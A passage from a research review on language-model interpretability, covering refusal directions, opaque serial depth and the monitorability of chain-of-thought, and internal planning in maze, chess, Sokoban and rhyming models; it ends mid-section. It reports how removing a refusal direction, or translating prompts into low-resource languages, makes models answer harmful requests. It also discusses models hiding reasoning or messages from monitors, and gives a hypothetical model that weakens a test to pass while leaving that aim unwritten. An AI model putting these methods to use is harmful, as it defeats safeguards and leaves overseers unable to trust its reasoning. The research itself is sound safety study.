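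Zhao and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Moving a model's activations along either one could make it refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two directions, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Moving along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while moving along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

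A reader commenting on the researchers' summary of this work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that a model that answers "No" has not refused to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making words of refusal more likely. If so, the 2024 direction might represent how a refusal begins, which is narrower than the decision to decline a request in the forecast. The experiment does not show which of the two the direction represents.

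*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test on other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, moving activations along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the model's judgments. An effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared under a stricter control, so the causal evidence does not yet cover all model families.

Fine-tuning experiments also provide evidence that models judge whether a request is harmful separately from deciding whether to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the models' internal representation of harmfulness. A detector built from this representation performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. A developer could therefore use the representation to detect harmful requests even when the model fails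 to refuse them.

The theory also predicts that judgments of harm will vary more than the decision to refuse. According to the researchers' summary, harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. But *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) estimated directions for many kinds of harm and found that together they span a subspace with very few dimensions. The two results are compatible if kinds of harm differ from each other in only a few ways. However, the theory predicts a large variety of judgments, and a handful of shared dimensions is only slightly more than Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal itself.

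### Eleven kinds of refusal

Nearly all of this research concerned harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied refusals unrelated to safety. They assembled 11 sets of prompts. Some asked for hate speech, help with crimes or professional advice that a model is not qualified to give. Others left out necessary information, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as if it had a body. One set contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Joad and colleagues estimated a refusal direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

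The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities or information.

Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused, which Joad and colleagues describe as a single control knob. They used 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, chosen so that the unaltered model was right on exactly half. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer, depending on the direction. The directions made it more likely to refuse but no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

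The results at the strongest setting overstate how similar the directions are, because the model refuses almost everything at that setting. At weaker settings, the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually but showed the same trade-off. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Directions from prompts that treated the model as human led it to stress that it was not, while those from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion. Other directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

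Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find which features made up the directions. In both models that had suitable autoencoders, a small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. Combining the features most associated with each kind of refusal reproduced its direction closely, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. Some of the shared features seemed to concern harm in one set of prompts and missing abilities in another, so a feature can be part of the core without having one clear meaning.

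Removing directions revealed more differences than adding them. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30% to 50% of the non-safety prompts. This contradicts the strictest version of the prediction, in which every refusal depends on one decision along one direction.

They also removed a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets. The table shows how many refusals turned into other replies on a pool of prompts that the models had originally refused:

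| | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 separate directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective separate direction | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixed direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Geometry helps explain why the mixed direction did so much better. If every pair of the 11 directions had a similarity of 0.5, their average would have a similarity of 0.74 with each of them. The side effect of removing a direction depends on the square of the similarity, so removing one of the 11 would weaken each of the others by 25%, while removing the average would weaken all 11 by 55%. The forecast suggests that the directions should share a component like this. However, the safety direction changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared.

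*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For example, a model might refuse to find someone's phone number because the person is fictional or because the number is private. Each set contained one request for each kind of refusal and two similar requests that the model should answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

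That is higher than the typical figure from Joad and colleagues, perhaps because the prompts had the same topics and wording. Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. This follows from the similarity, so it adds no further evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would each have 71% of their length along that line.

In a second, more informative test, Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish safety refusals from their answerable counterparts, and it classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge-based pairs correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge-based pairs classified only 58% to 63% of the safety pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Signs that a person or fact doesn't exist are apparently of little use for detecting harmful requests, whereas the difference between safety refusals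 and answers includes something more general. Signals specific to each kind of refusal became prominent in the upper layers. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson compared four open models from different developers. Three of them took the same test, in which Reblitz-Richardson removed a single refusal direction and measured how often the model refused harmful requests and how accurately it judged moral scenarios:

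| | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, one direction controlled refusal, and removing it changed moral judgment no more than removing random directions did. In Llama, removing the direction only halved the refusals and also damaged moral judgment, so refusal and moral judgment are less separable in that model.

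The difference may come from the information the decision uses. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the internal activations between matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling and one for help with honest bookkeeping. In OLMo, swapping only the 16 main directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgment but 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction worked about as well for refusal as swapping all 16, which suggests that OLMo's refusals depend on a signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama, a similar swap reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. The size of OLMo's gap is uncertain because the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests.

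The two models also behave differently, with OLMo refusing only about 17% of requests with the most harmful intent and Llama refusing nine out of ten. If refusing on intent requires more judgments than refusing on signs of harm, a theory that starts from the function could predict that Llama's decision would use more information. But this would require stating each model's refusal function separately rather than making one forecast for "refusal".

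GPT-OSS-20B, the fourth model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Using requests in many categories, Reblitz-Richardson estimated a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Removing it turned only 4% of refusals on new requests into coherent answers. Removing a direction estimated at the last token of the reasoning changed none. Removing one averaged over the whole reasoning stopped 88% of the refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

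Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in GPT-OSS comes from many small contributions spread across the written reasoning, and that no single direction is a bottleneck. Other tests fit the idea that the model's decision can change while it reasons. Changing the analysis in the reasoning made the model refuse all seven harmless requests in one test. It also made the model answer six of ten requests it would otherwise refuse, or five when Reblitz-Richardson repeated that test. If the decision can change at each step, refusal would be hard to control from any one point.

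A controlling direction may exist even though none was found. All three candidates were differences between averages, and Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to find effective directions that such averages miss. Still, the result shows that the 2024 finding can't be assumed to hold for models that reason in writing.

### Other languages

Translation is a good test of the forecast because it changes how a model must recognize a harmful request but not whether it should refuse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing a refusal direction estimated from English prompts greatly reduced refusals in every language. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost equally well, and the directions from different languages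 were roughly parallel.

The models nevertheless refused much less often in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% of the same requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English. This would mean that the languages share the refusal decision, but that it receives too weak a signal in some of them.

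*Minionese* (2026), a study of three models, supports this explanation. Its main refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests in many languages, but the separation was close to zero in the weakest group of languages. The study attributes these failures to a collapse in the model's representation of harm at an earlier stage. It also searched for more directions that would work across languages, but the separation fell steeply after the first, and it concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. Wollschläger and colleagues found five dimensions, but the search in *Minionese* penalized directions that failed outside English.

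Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, testing them on Qwen2.5-14B. The last column of the table is a score that would be 1 if the model's activations separated harmful and harmless prompts perfectly and close to 0 if the two overlapped:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
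| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Directions estimated from English and Belarusian worked in most of the other languages. Those estimated from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. This would make sense if the model rarely recognizes harm in these languages, because the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts would then contain little information about refusal.

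Ivanova also added the English refusal direction as the model responded to harmful requests. The share of requests it answered fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but the direction that produces refusals in English has only a partial effect in those languages. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, though the evidence so far comes from one model.

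### Spoken requests

An audio language model typically combines a speech-processing component with a text model that has already had safety training. The theory would predict that the decision to refuse occurs in the text model, where the same mechanism can handle both written and spoken requests.

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested five such systems. They measured how strongly the first word of the reply favored refusal over compliance, on a logarithmic scale. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this margin averaged 6.85 for harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of the text model lowered it by 7.10, while removing the corresponding direction where the speech component connects to the text model lowered it by 0.013. Refusal in the other four systems also depended mainly on middle and late layers of the text model. A direction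 estimated from written prompts had 99% as much effect on spoken prompts as the direction estimated from audio.

The size of the effect depended on the comparison prompts. The original harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the direction may have partly captured a difference in style. With more natural harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, although it was still far larger than at layer 8.

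At layer 8, a simple readout could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. A signal can be readable at a layer where the model doesn't depend on it, or where later layers can replace it. This is a reason to be cautious about the sequence Son and colleagues propose. The two refusal directions in their models agreed most between a quarter and halfway through the network, a range that includes layer 8, but agreement alone doesn't show that refusal is already determined by then.

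Shifting the margin also doesn't always change behavior. Removing the direction shifted the margin by similar amounts in four of the systems, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from none in DeSTA2.5 to 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Some of this variation may be due to how strongly each system initially favored refusal.

### Scoring the forecast

| Prediction | Score | Main evidence against it |
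|---|---|---|
| Kinds of refusal share a narrow decision | Partly right | Non-safety refusals survive the removal of the safety direction, and no tested direction controls GPT-OSS |
| The judgments are broader than the decision | Unclear | Directions for many kinds of harm span few dimensions |
| The judgments are separate from the decision | Right in most models tested | Removing Llama's refusal direction damages its moral judgment |
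| The reason reaches the reply separately | Probably right | The evidence on the wording of refusals consists mainly of examples |

The results across languages best support the first and third predictions together. A model that recognizes harm poorly in Tajik but can still refuse in Tajik when it receives the right internal signal has at least two stages, and the second works to some extent without the first. The prediction about breadth did worst, partly because it did not specify how many dimensions the judgments should have, so neither five nor fifty would have refuted it.

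Approximation theory's successes also have other possible explanations. Wollschläger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often encode concepts, both simple and complex, along single directions. If nearly every behavior has a controlling direction, finding one for refusal is weak evidence that refusal has a shared decision. Safety training that taught models a few standard openings could also produce a narrow refusal signal without any pressure to save units.

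To give the theory real support, researchers would need to compare refusal with a behavior that has equally varied grounds but no common choice, such as adapting the tone of a reply to the user. The count of units gives no reason to expect one narrow control point for that kind of behavior. If it had a controlling direction as effective as refusal's, the first prediction would have been correct, but not for the reason the theory gives.

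### Control and computation

One direction can control a behavior that many components compute, as the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. For refusal, many components could each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream. The count of units is a reason to expect the model to pass on one number, but it does not predict how many components will produce that number.

Reblitz-Richardson traced how much each component contributes to the refusal signal in OLMo, where removing one direction can eliminate refusal. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution to the signal, the top ten accounted for 45%, and 67 heads, spread over several layers, accounted for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written to the signal. Refusal in OLMo is therefore highly localized by the steering test but much less so by a count of components.

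It is hard to say whether 67 heads is a large number without the same count for another behavior in the same model. It is also unclear what the heads do. None of the ten largest contributors simply copied a harm signal or carried recognizable moral content. A researcher who examined these ten one at a time would have found none to label "recognizes danger", and some might have looked irrelevant.

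The signal appears at the token just before the reply. In all four of Reblitz-Richardson's models, activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at the tokens of the request itself. The models' moral judgments also pass through this token, so the low dimensionality is a feature of the position in the prompt and not evidence that refusal in particular has a compact mechanism.

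Even the place where refusal can be controlled depends on the method. Reblitz-Richardson eliminated OLMo's refusals by removing the direction from the weights of one layer. Removing the same direction from that model's activations at a single layer changed 50 of 100 decisions, 33 of them from answering to refusing. Foo and Lee caution that their own results from such tests show where the tendency to refuse depends on a direction, but not where the model computes refusal.

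A developer can use a control point as a warning signal without understanding the computation. It is harder to predict whether the model will refuse a request unlike any it has been tested on, because researchers would have to explain how the dozens of heads and the MLPs compute their contributions to the signal from the words of the request, and the direction alone does not show this.

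## Goal pursuit: limits on depth and what has been found inside models

To choose its actions well, a model that pursues a goal may have to work out what each action would lead to, what it could do next, and so on. This reasoning is serial because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The number of layers in a transformer limits how many serial steps it can take internally. The theory of depth therefore supports the forecast that a language model has to write down part of its reasoning when it works out a long plan. This forecast about goal pursuit has no counterpart for refusal.

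### Why long computations pass through text

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual streams as updated by the layers below. Attention gives a position access to earlier positions, but only to results from lower layers. During one pass, information can therefore move up through the layers and on to later positions, but not back to lower layers. A longer text gives the model more to process in parallel without increasing the number of layers that run in sequence.

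A model can get around this limit by writing tokens, because each one goes back into the first layer. By writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out a computation about 1,000 times as long as a single pass. However, only the chosen tokens, which people can also read, return to the first layer. Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits of information. The residual stream at one position holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

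### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate, such as a written token. To measure this length, they translate the network into a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, for example by adding them, or apply a simple function such as the ReLU to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. They count gates rather than layers because one layer can do much more than another.

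The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger than the network. Without this size limit, a huge lookup table could replace any long computation with a short one.

One of their examples is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Total |
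|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The four units in a layer work at the same time, so together they count only once toward depth. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit first adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums. The longest path has 9 gates, so the network's depth is at most 9.

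In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Depth therefore grows very slowly with the length of the text, T:

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text length raises the largest model's bound by only 20 steps. That model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

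All these figures are upper bounds, because any circuit that computes the function provides one, while finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. A trained model may also use little of its available depth, for example if its layers contribute mostly independently to the output. So although a low bound can rule out long hidden computations, a model with a high bound may not perform any.

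### Planning problems and shallow circuits

The forecast is useful only if some planning needs many serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes. In these, each action leads to several possible states with given probabilities, and the planner looks for the choices with the highest expected reward. An ordinary computer can solve this problem in polynomial time. But if polynomial-size circuits could solve it with a depth that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, then such circuits could solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

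Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuits exist, but nobody has proved it. The forecast about planning therefore rests on a conjecture, unlike the depth separation theorems. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not refute this conjecture, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not provide a way to shorten polynomial-time computations by running their steps in parallel. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) still says experts believe that circuits of limited depth and reasonable size cannot compute many simple functions.

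Not all planning is hard in this way. Suppose an agent knows the map of a maze with 64 squares and needs the shortest route. A circuit that has the shortest distances for all routes of up to k steps can extend them to 2k steps by trying every square as the halfway point. For each pair of squares, it adds the distances to and from each of the 64 halfway points in one round, then finds the smallest sum in six more. Six doublings take 42 rounds and cover all routes of up to 64 steps. The circuit has about three million gates, but its depth is less than a hundredth of the bound for Gemma 3 1B.

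A model with enough width could therefore plan a route through such a maze without writing anything. The argument is stronger when the results of actions are uncertain, or when there are too many possible situations to list, as in chess. Even then, the theory only describes how the required depth grows with problem size. It does not give the number of steps a particular plan needs, so there is no figure to compare with 4,490 to show that Gemma must write the plan down.

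Training can also make serial steps unnecessary. A model trained on many similar problems may have stored their solutions in its weights and can retrieve a plan instead of computing one. The forecast applies only to plans the model has to compute when it gets the problem.

### A measure that developers can fix before training

Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. One of their suggestions is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, but developers can run this test only on a trained model.

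Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, first proposed a stricter rule in September 2026. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
2. Developers have not added outputs without an established meaning, such as vectors or invented symbols.
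3. Developers have not modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

A developer can check all of this from the planned design, training and use of the model. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth under this rule is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the width raises the result only to 5,580, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

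Sheffield and colleagues also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Because the bound for the same model changes with the definition of a gate, the absolute numbers mean little, and comparisons are useful only between models measured in the same way. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

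Changing a model's design could increase depth much faster. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so 1,000 steps of reasoning multiply the depth by 1,000. A looped transformer runs through its layers several times before each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. If a model can repeatedly read and rewrite a memory made of activations, the number of layers no longer limits its depth. Recurrent layers, which pass an internal state from one token to the next, can make depth grow in proportion to the length of the text. But some recurrent layers, such as those in Mamba models, add only moderate depth because a much shallower parallel circuit can do the same calculation.

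These designs may already matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues report that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. They consider added depth a plausible contributor but do not know the cause. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Depth is also an imperfect proxy for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, and these simple operations add 12,200 steps to its depth. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth, because the operations use no learned parameters and could not support dangerous reasoning.

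### What the text may leave out

A model that has to use text for a long computation may still give an incomplete or misleading account of it in that text. Under Redwood's rule, written reasoning counts as readable even if it becomes garbled during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite proofs that transformers could in principle hide messages undetectably in ordinary-looking text.

Some evidence suggests that current models rarely hide reasoning in what they write. In experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, models that could succeed at a task only by reasoning in writing had difficulty hiding that reasoning from a monitor. Sheffield and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which training on paraphrased reasoning led to about the same performance as training on the original. If the model had relied on a code hidden in the exact wording, paraphrasing should have destroyed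 the code and lowered performance.

A model can leave the purpose of a plan out of its written reasoning more easily than the steps. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests and decides to weaken one of them. It might need to write down how the files depend on each other to work out the change. But keeping the aim of getting a high score takes no long computation, so the depth limit doesn't force the model to write that aim down. Models may also come to use their existing depth better, so Lindsey's 2026 report that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning does not imply that the model's depth changed.

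### Goals, searches and habits

Whatever a model leaves unwritten, researchers would have to find inside it. An agent's behavior may look goal-directed because of several different mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the network contains | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | A representation of the target | Change it and see whether the agent heads for the new target |
| Search | Possible plans, compared by their predicted results | Look for plans that the network considers and rejects, or that improve with more computing time |
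| Habit | Rules that link situations to actions | Create situations in which the habit and the goal call for different actions |

One agent can have all of these. It may also have a world model, such as a map of its surroundings, which would help it search but does not show that it has a goal. A plan is a representation of the agent's own future actions, and the agent may have found it by searching or learned it in training.

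The depth limit applies to search, not to a stored goal or a simple habit, since neither needs a long chain of steps. Counting units gives some reason to expect a stored goal, because a network whose many decisions depend on one target can save units by representing the target once. The same reasoning favored implementing refusal as a single narrow decision. Both arguments depend on training finding the more efficient layout.

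### Eleven channels for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a stored goal in a 3.5-million-parameter network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others.

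The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for path length. An agent that considered only the number of steps would ignore straight-line distance, since a wall can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The network's attraction to cheese therefore seems to be partly a habit triggered by visible cheese.

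About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the most likely action at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations could send the network to a different part of the maze.

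This control was incomplete. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, a score for how readily the network took the path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed. Like Csordás and colleagues' networks with two adders, this network learned more copies than it needed, whereas the efficient layout would have represented the target once.

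It is also unclear whether the 11 channels represent a goal or just the location of the cheese. Subtracting the activations that cheese adds often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, and adding them did not make the network seek cheese more. The tendency to approach the location must depend on how later layers use these channels, which Mini and colleagues did not trace. They located information about the target and a way to redirect the agent, but they did not find a plan or a search.

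### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have a better chance of finding a plan in a chess network, because they know the best sequence of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They left out the separate search program that the engine normally uses with it. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

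They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's second move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on the square where the second move lands.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, doing this at the landing square of the second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

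One attention head in layer 12 often moved information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just one of its 4,096 attention weights to zero had an effect at least equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all the others together had a much smaller effect. A simple readout of the activations also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

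Jenner and colleagues found part of a plan and showed that the network's choice of move depends on it. They examined only the winning line, so they did not show that the network searches. Evidence of a search would have to include other lines that the network evaluated but did not choose. The puzzles were also chosen because they probably require looking ahead, so the network may rely on simpler rules in ordinary positions.

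Such rules can override the plan. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the same network's top move after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

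The later layers favored safe moves, but most of the correct moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The learned preference for safe moves had overridden a correct plan, so a researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have mispredicted the network's move.

### Search in a Sokoban agent

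In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a three-layer recurrent network that had learned to play on an eight-by-eight board. The network keeps an internal state throughout the game and updates it three times before each action.

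For each square, the researchers trained simple readouts to predict whether the agent would later enter it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Drawn on the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the routes grew forward from a box, backward from a target, or both at once. In others, the agent started with a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked.

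Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent follow a worse plan. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the readouts' vectors to the internal state, marking the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. They made the same edits with random vectors as a control:

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
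|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan also improved when the agent had more time. Forcing it to stand still for five steps gave it 15 more updates, and the readouts predicted its later actions better after each of the first few updates. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage that these representations formed.

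This is stronger evidence of search than the chess study provides, although the evidence that the agent rejects plans comes from individual examples. It also fits the theory of depth. A recurrent network can continue a computation from one update to the next without producing readable output, and 15 updates of three layers amount to 45 layers of processing. An ordinary transformer could continue a computation past its last layer only through the tokens it writes.

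The plan was unusually easy to locate. A readout that used only the 32 numbers for one square did almost as well as one that also used the neighboring squares. But this network, like the chess network, is designed to give each square its own numbers. A language model has no such grid for planning a research project or a break-in, so its plans may be much harder to find.

### Planned rhymes

Poetry is a simple test of planning in language models, because a line has to lead up to its rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began writing that line.

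In a test on 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added the feature for a different word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for the planned word in only about half the poems. The method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a representation of a future word counts as planning only if it causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to prepare for it in the preceding text (backward planning). For example, a model about to write "accountant" must first choose "an" instead of "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Suppressing its features for the planned word made it less likely to choose "an" where "an" was correct.

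Planning over a whole line was weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward from the rhyme.

Later studies disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could also read the future rhyme from activations at the line break in models from three families. But swapping those activations showed that only Gemma 3 27B depended on them. The other models took the rhyme directly from the earlier rhyme word as they wrote. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer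 of the rhyme to the line break.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyming word there usually made the models start the next line with that word instead of ending with it. In a more direct test, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

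The disagreement may be partly due to differences between the tests. Adding a strong signal can make a model use information at a position where it normally would not, while swapping in activations from another poem shows what the model normally relies on there. It is therefore uncertain whether small models plan their rhymes, but size clearly affects how far ahead models plan.

These plans are consistent with the forecast about written reasoning. Choosing a rhyme takes few serial steps, so a model can do it in one pass, and later positions can retrieve the result through attention. A plan can therefore influence several words without appearing in the text. Depth limits how many serial steps a model can use to compute a plan in one pass, but not how long it can keep the plan.

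### Maps and plans in a language model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, on a task more like the mazes. The model received a grid as text and moved an agent toward a goal one step at a time.

Before the written reasoning began, a small neural network could identify the contents of about 70% of the squares from the model's activations. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A linear readout identified only 39% of the squares on 11 by 11 grids. The model therefore had a rough map of the grid, but a single direction per feature could not capture it.

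The map helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Some of these matches may be coincidences, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid.

Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves all at once:

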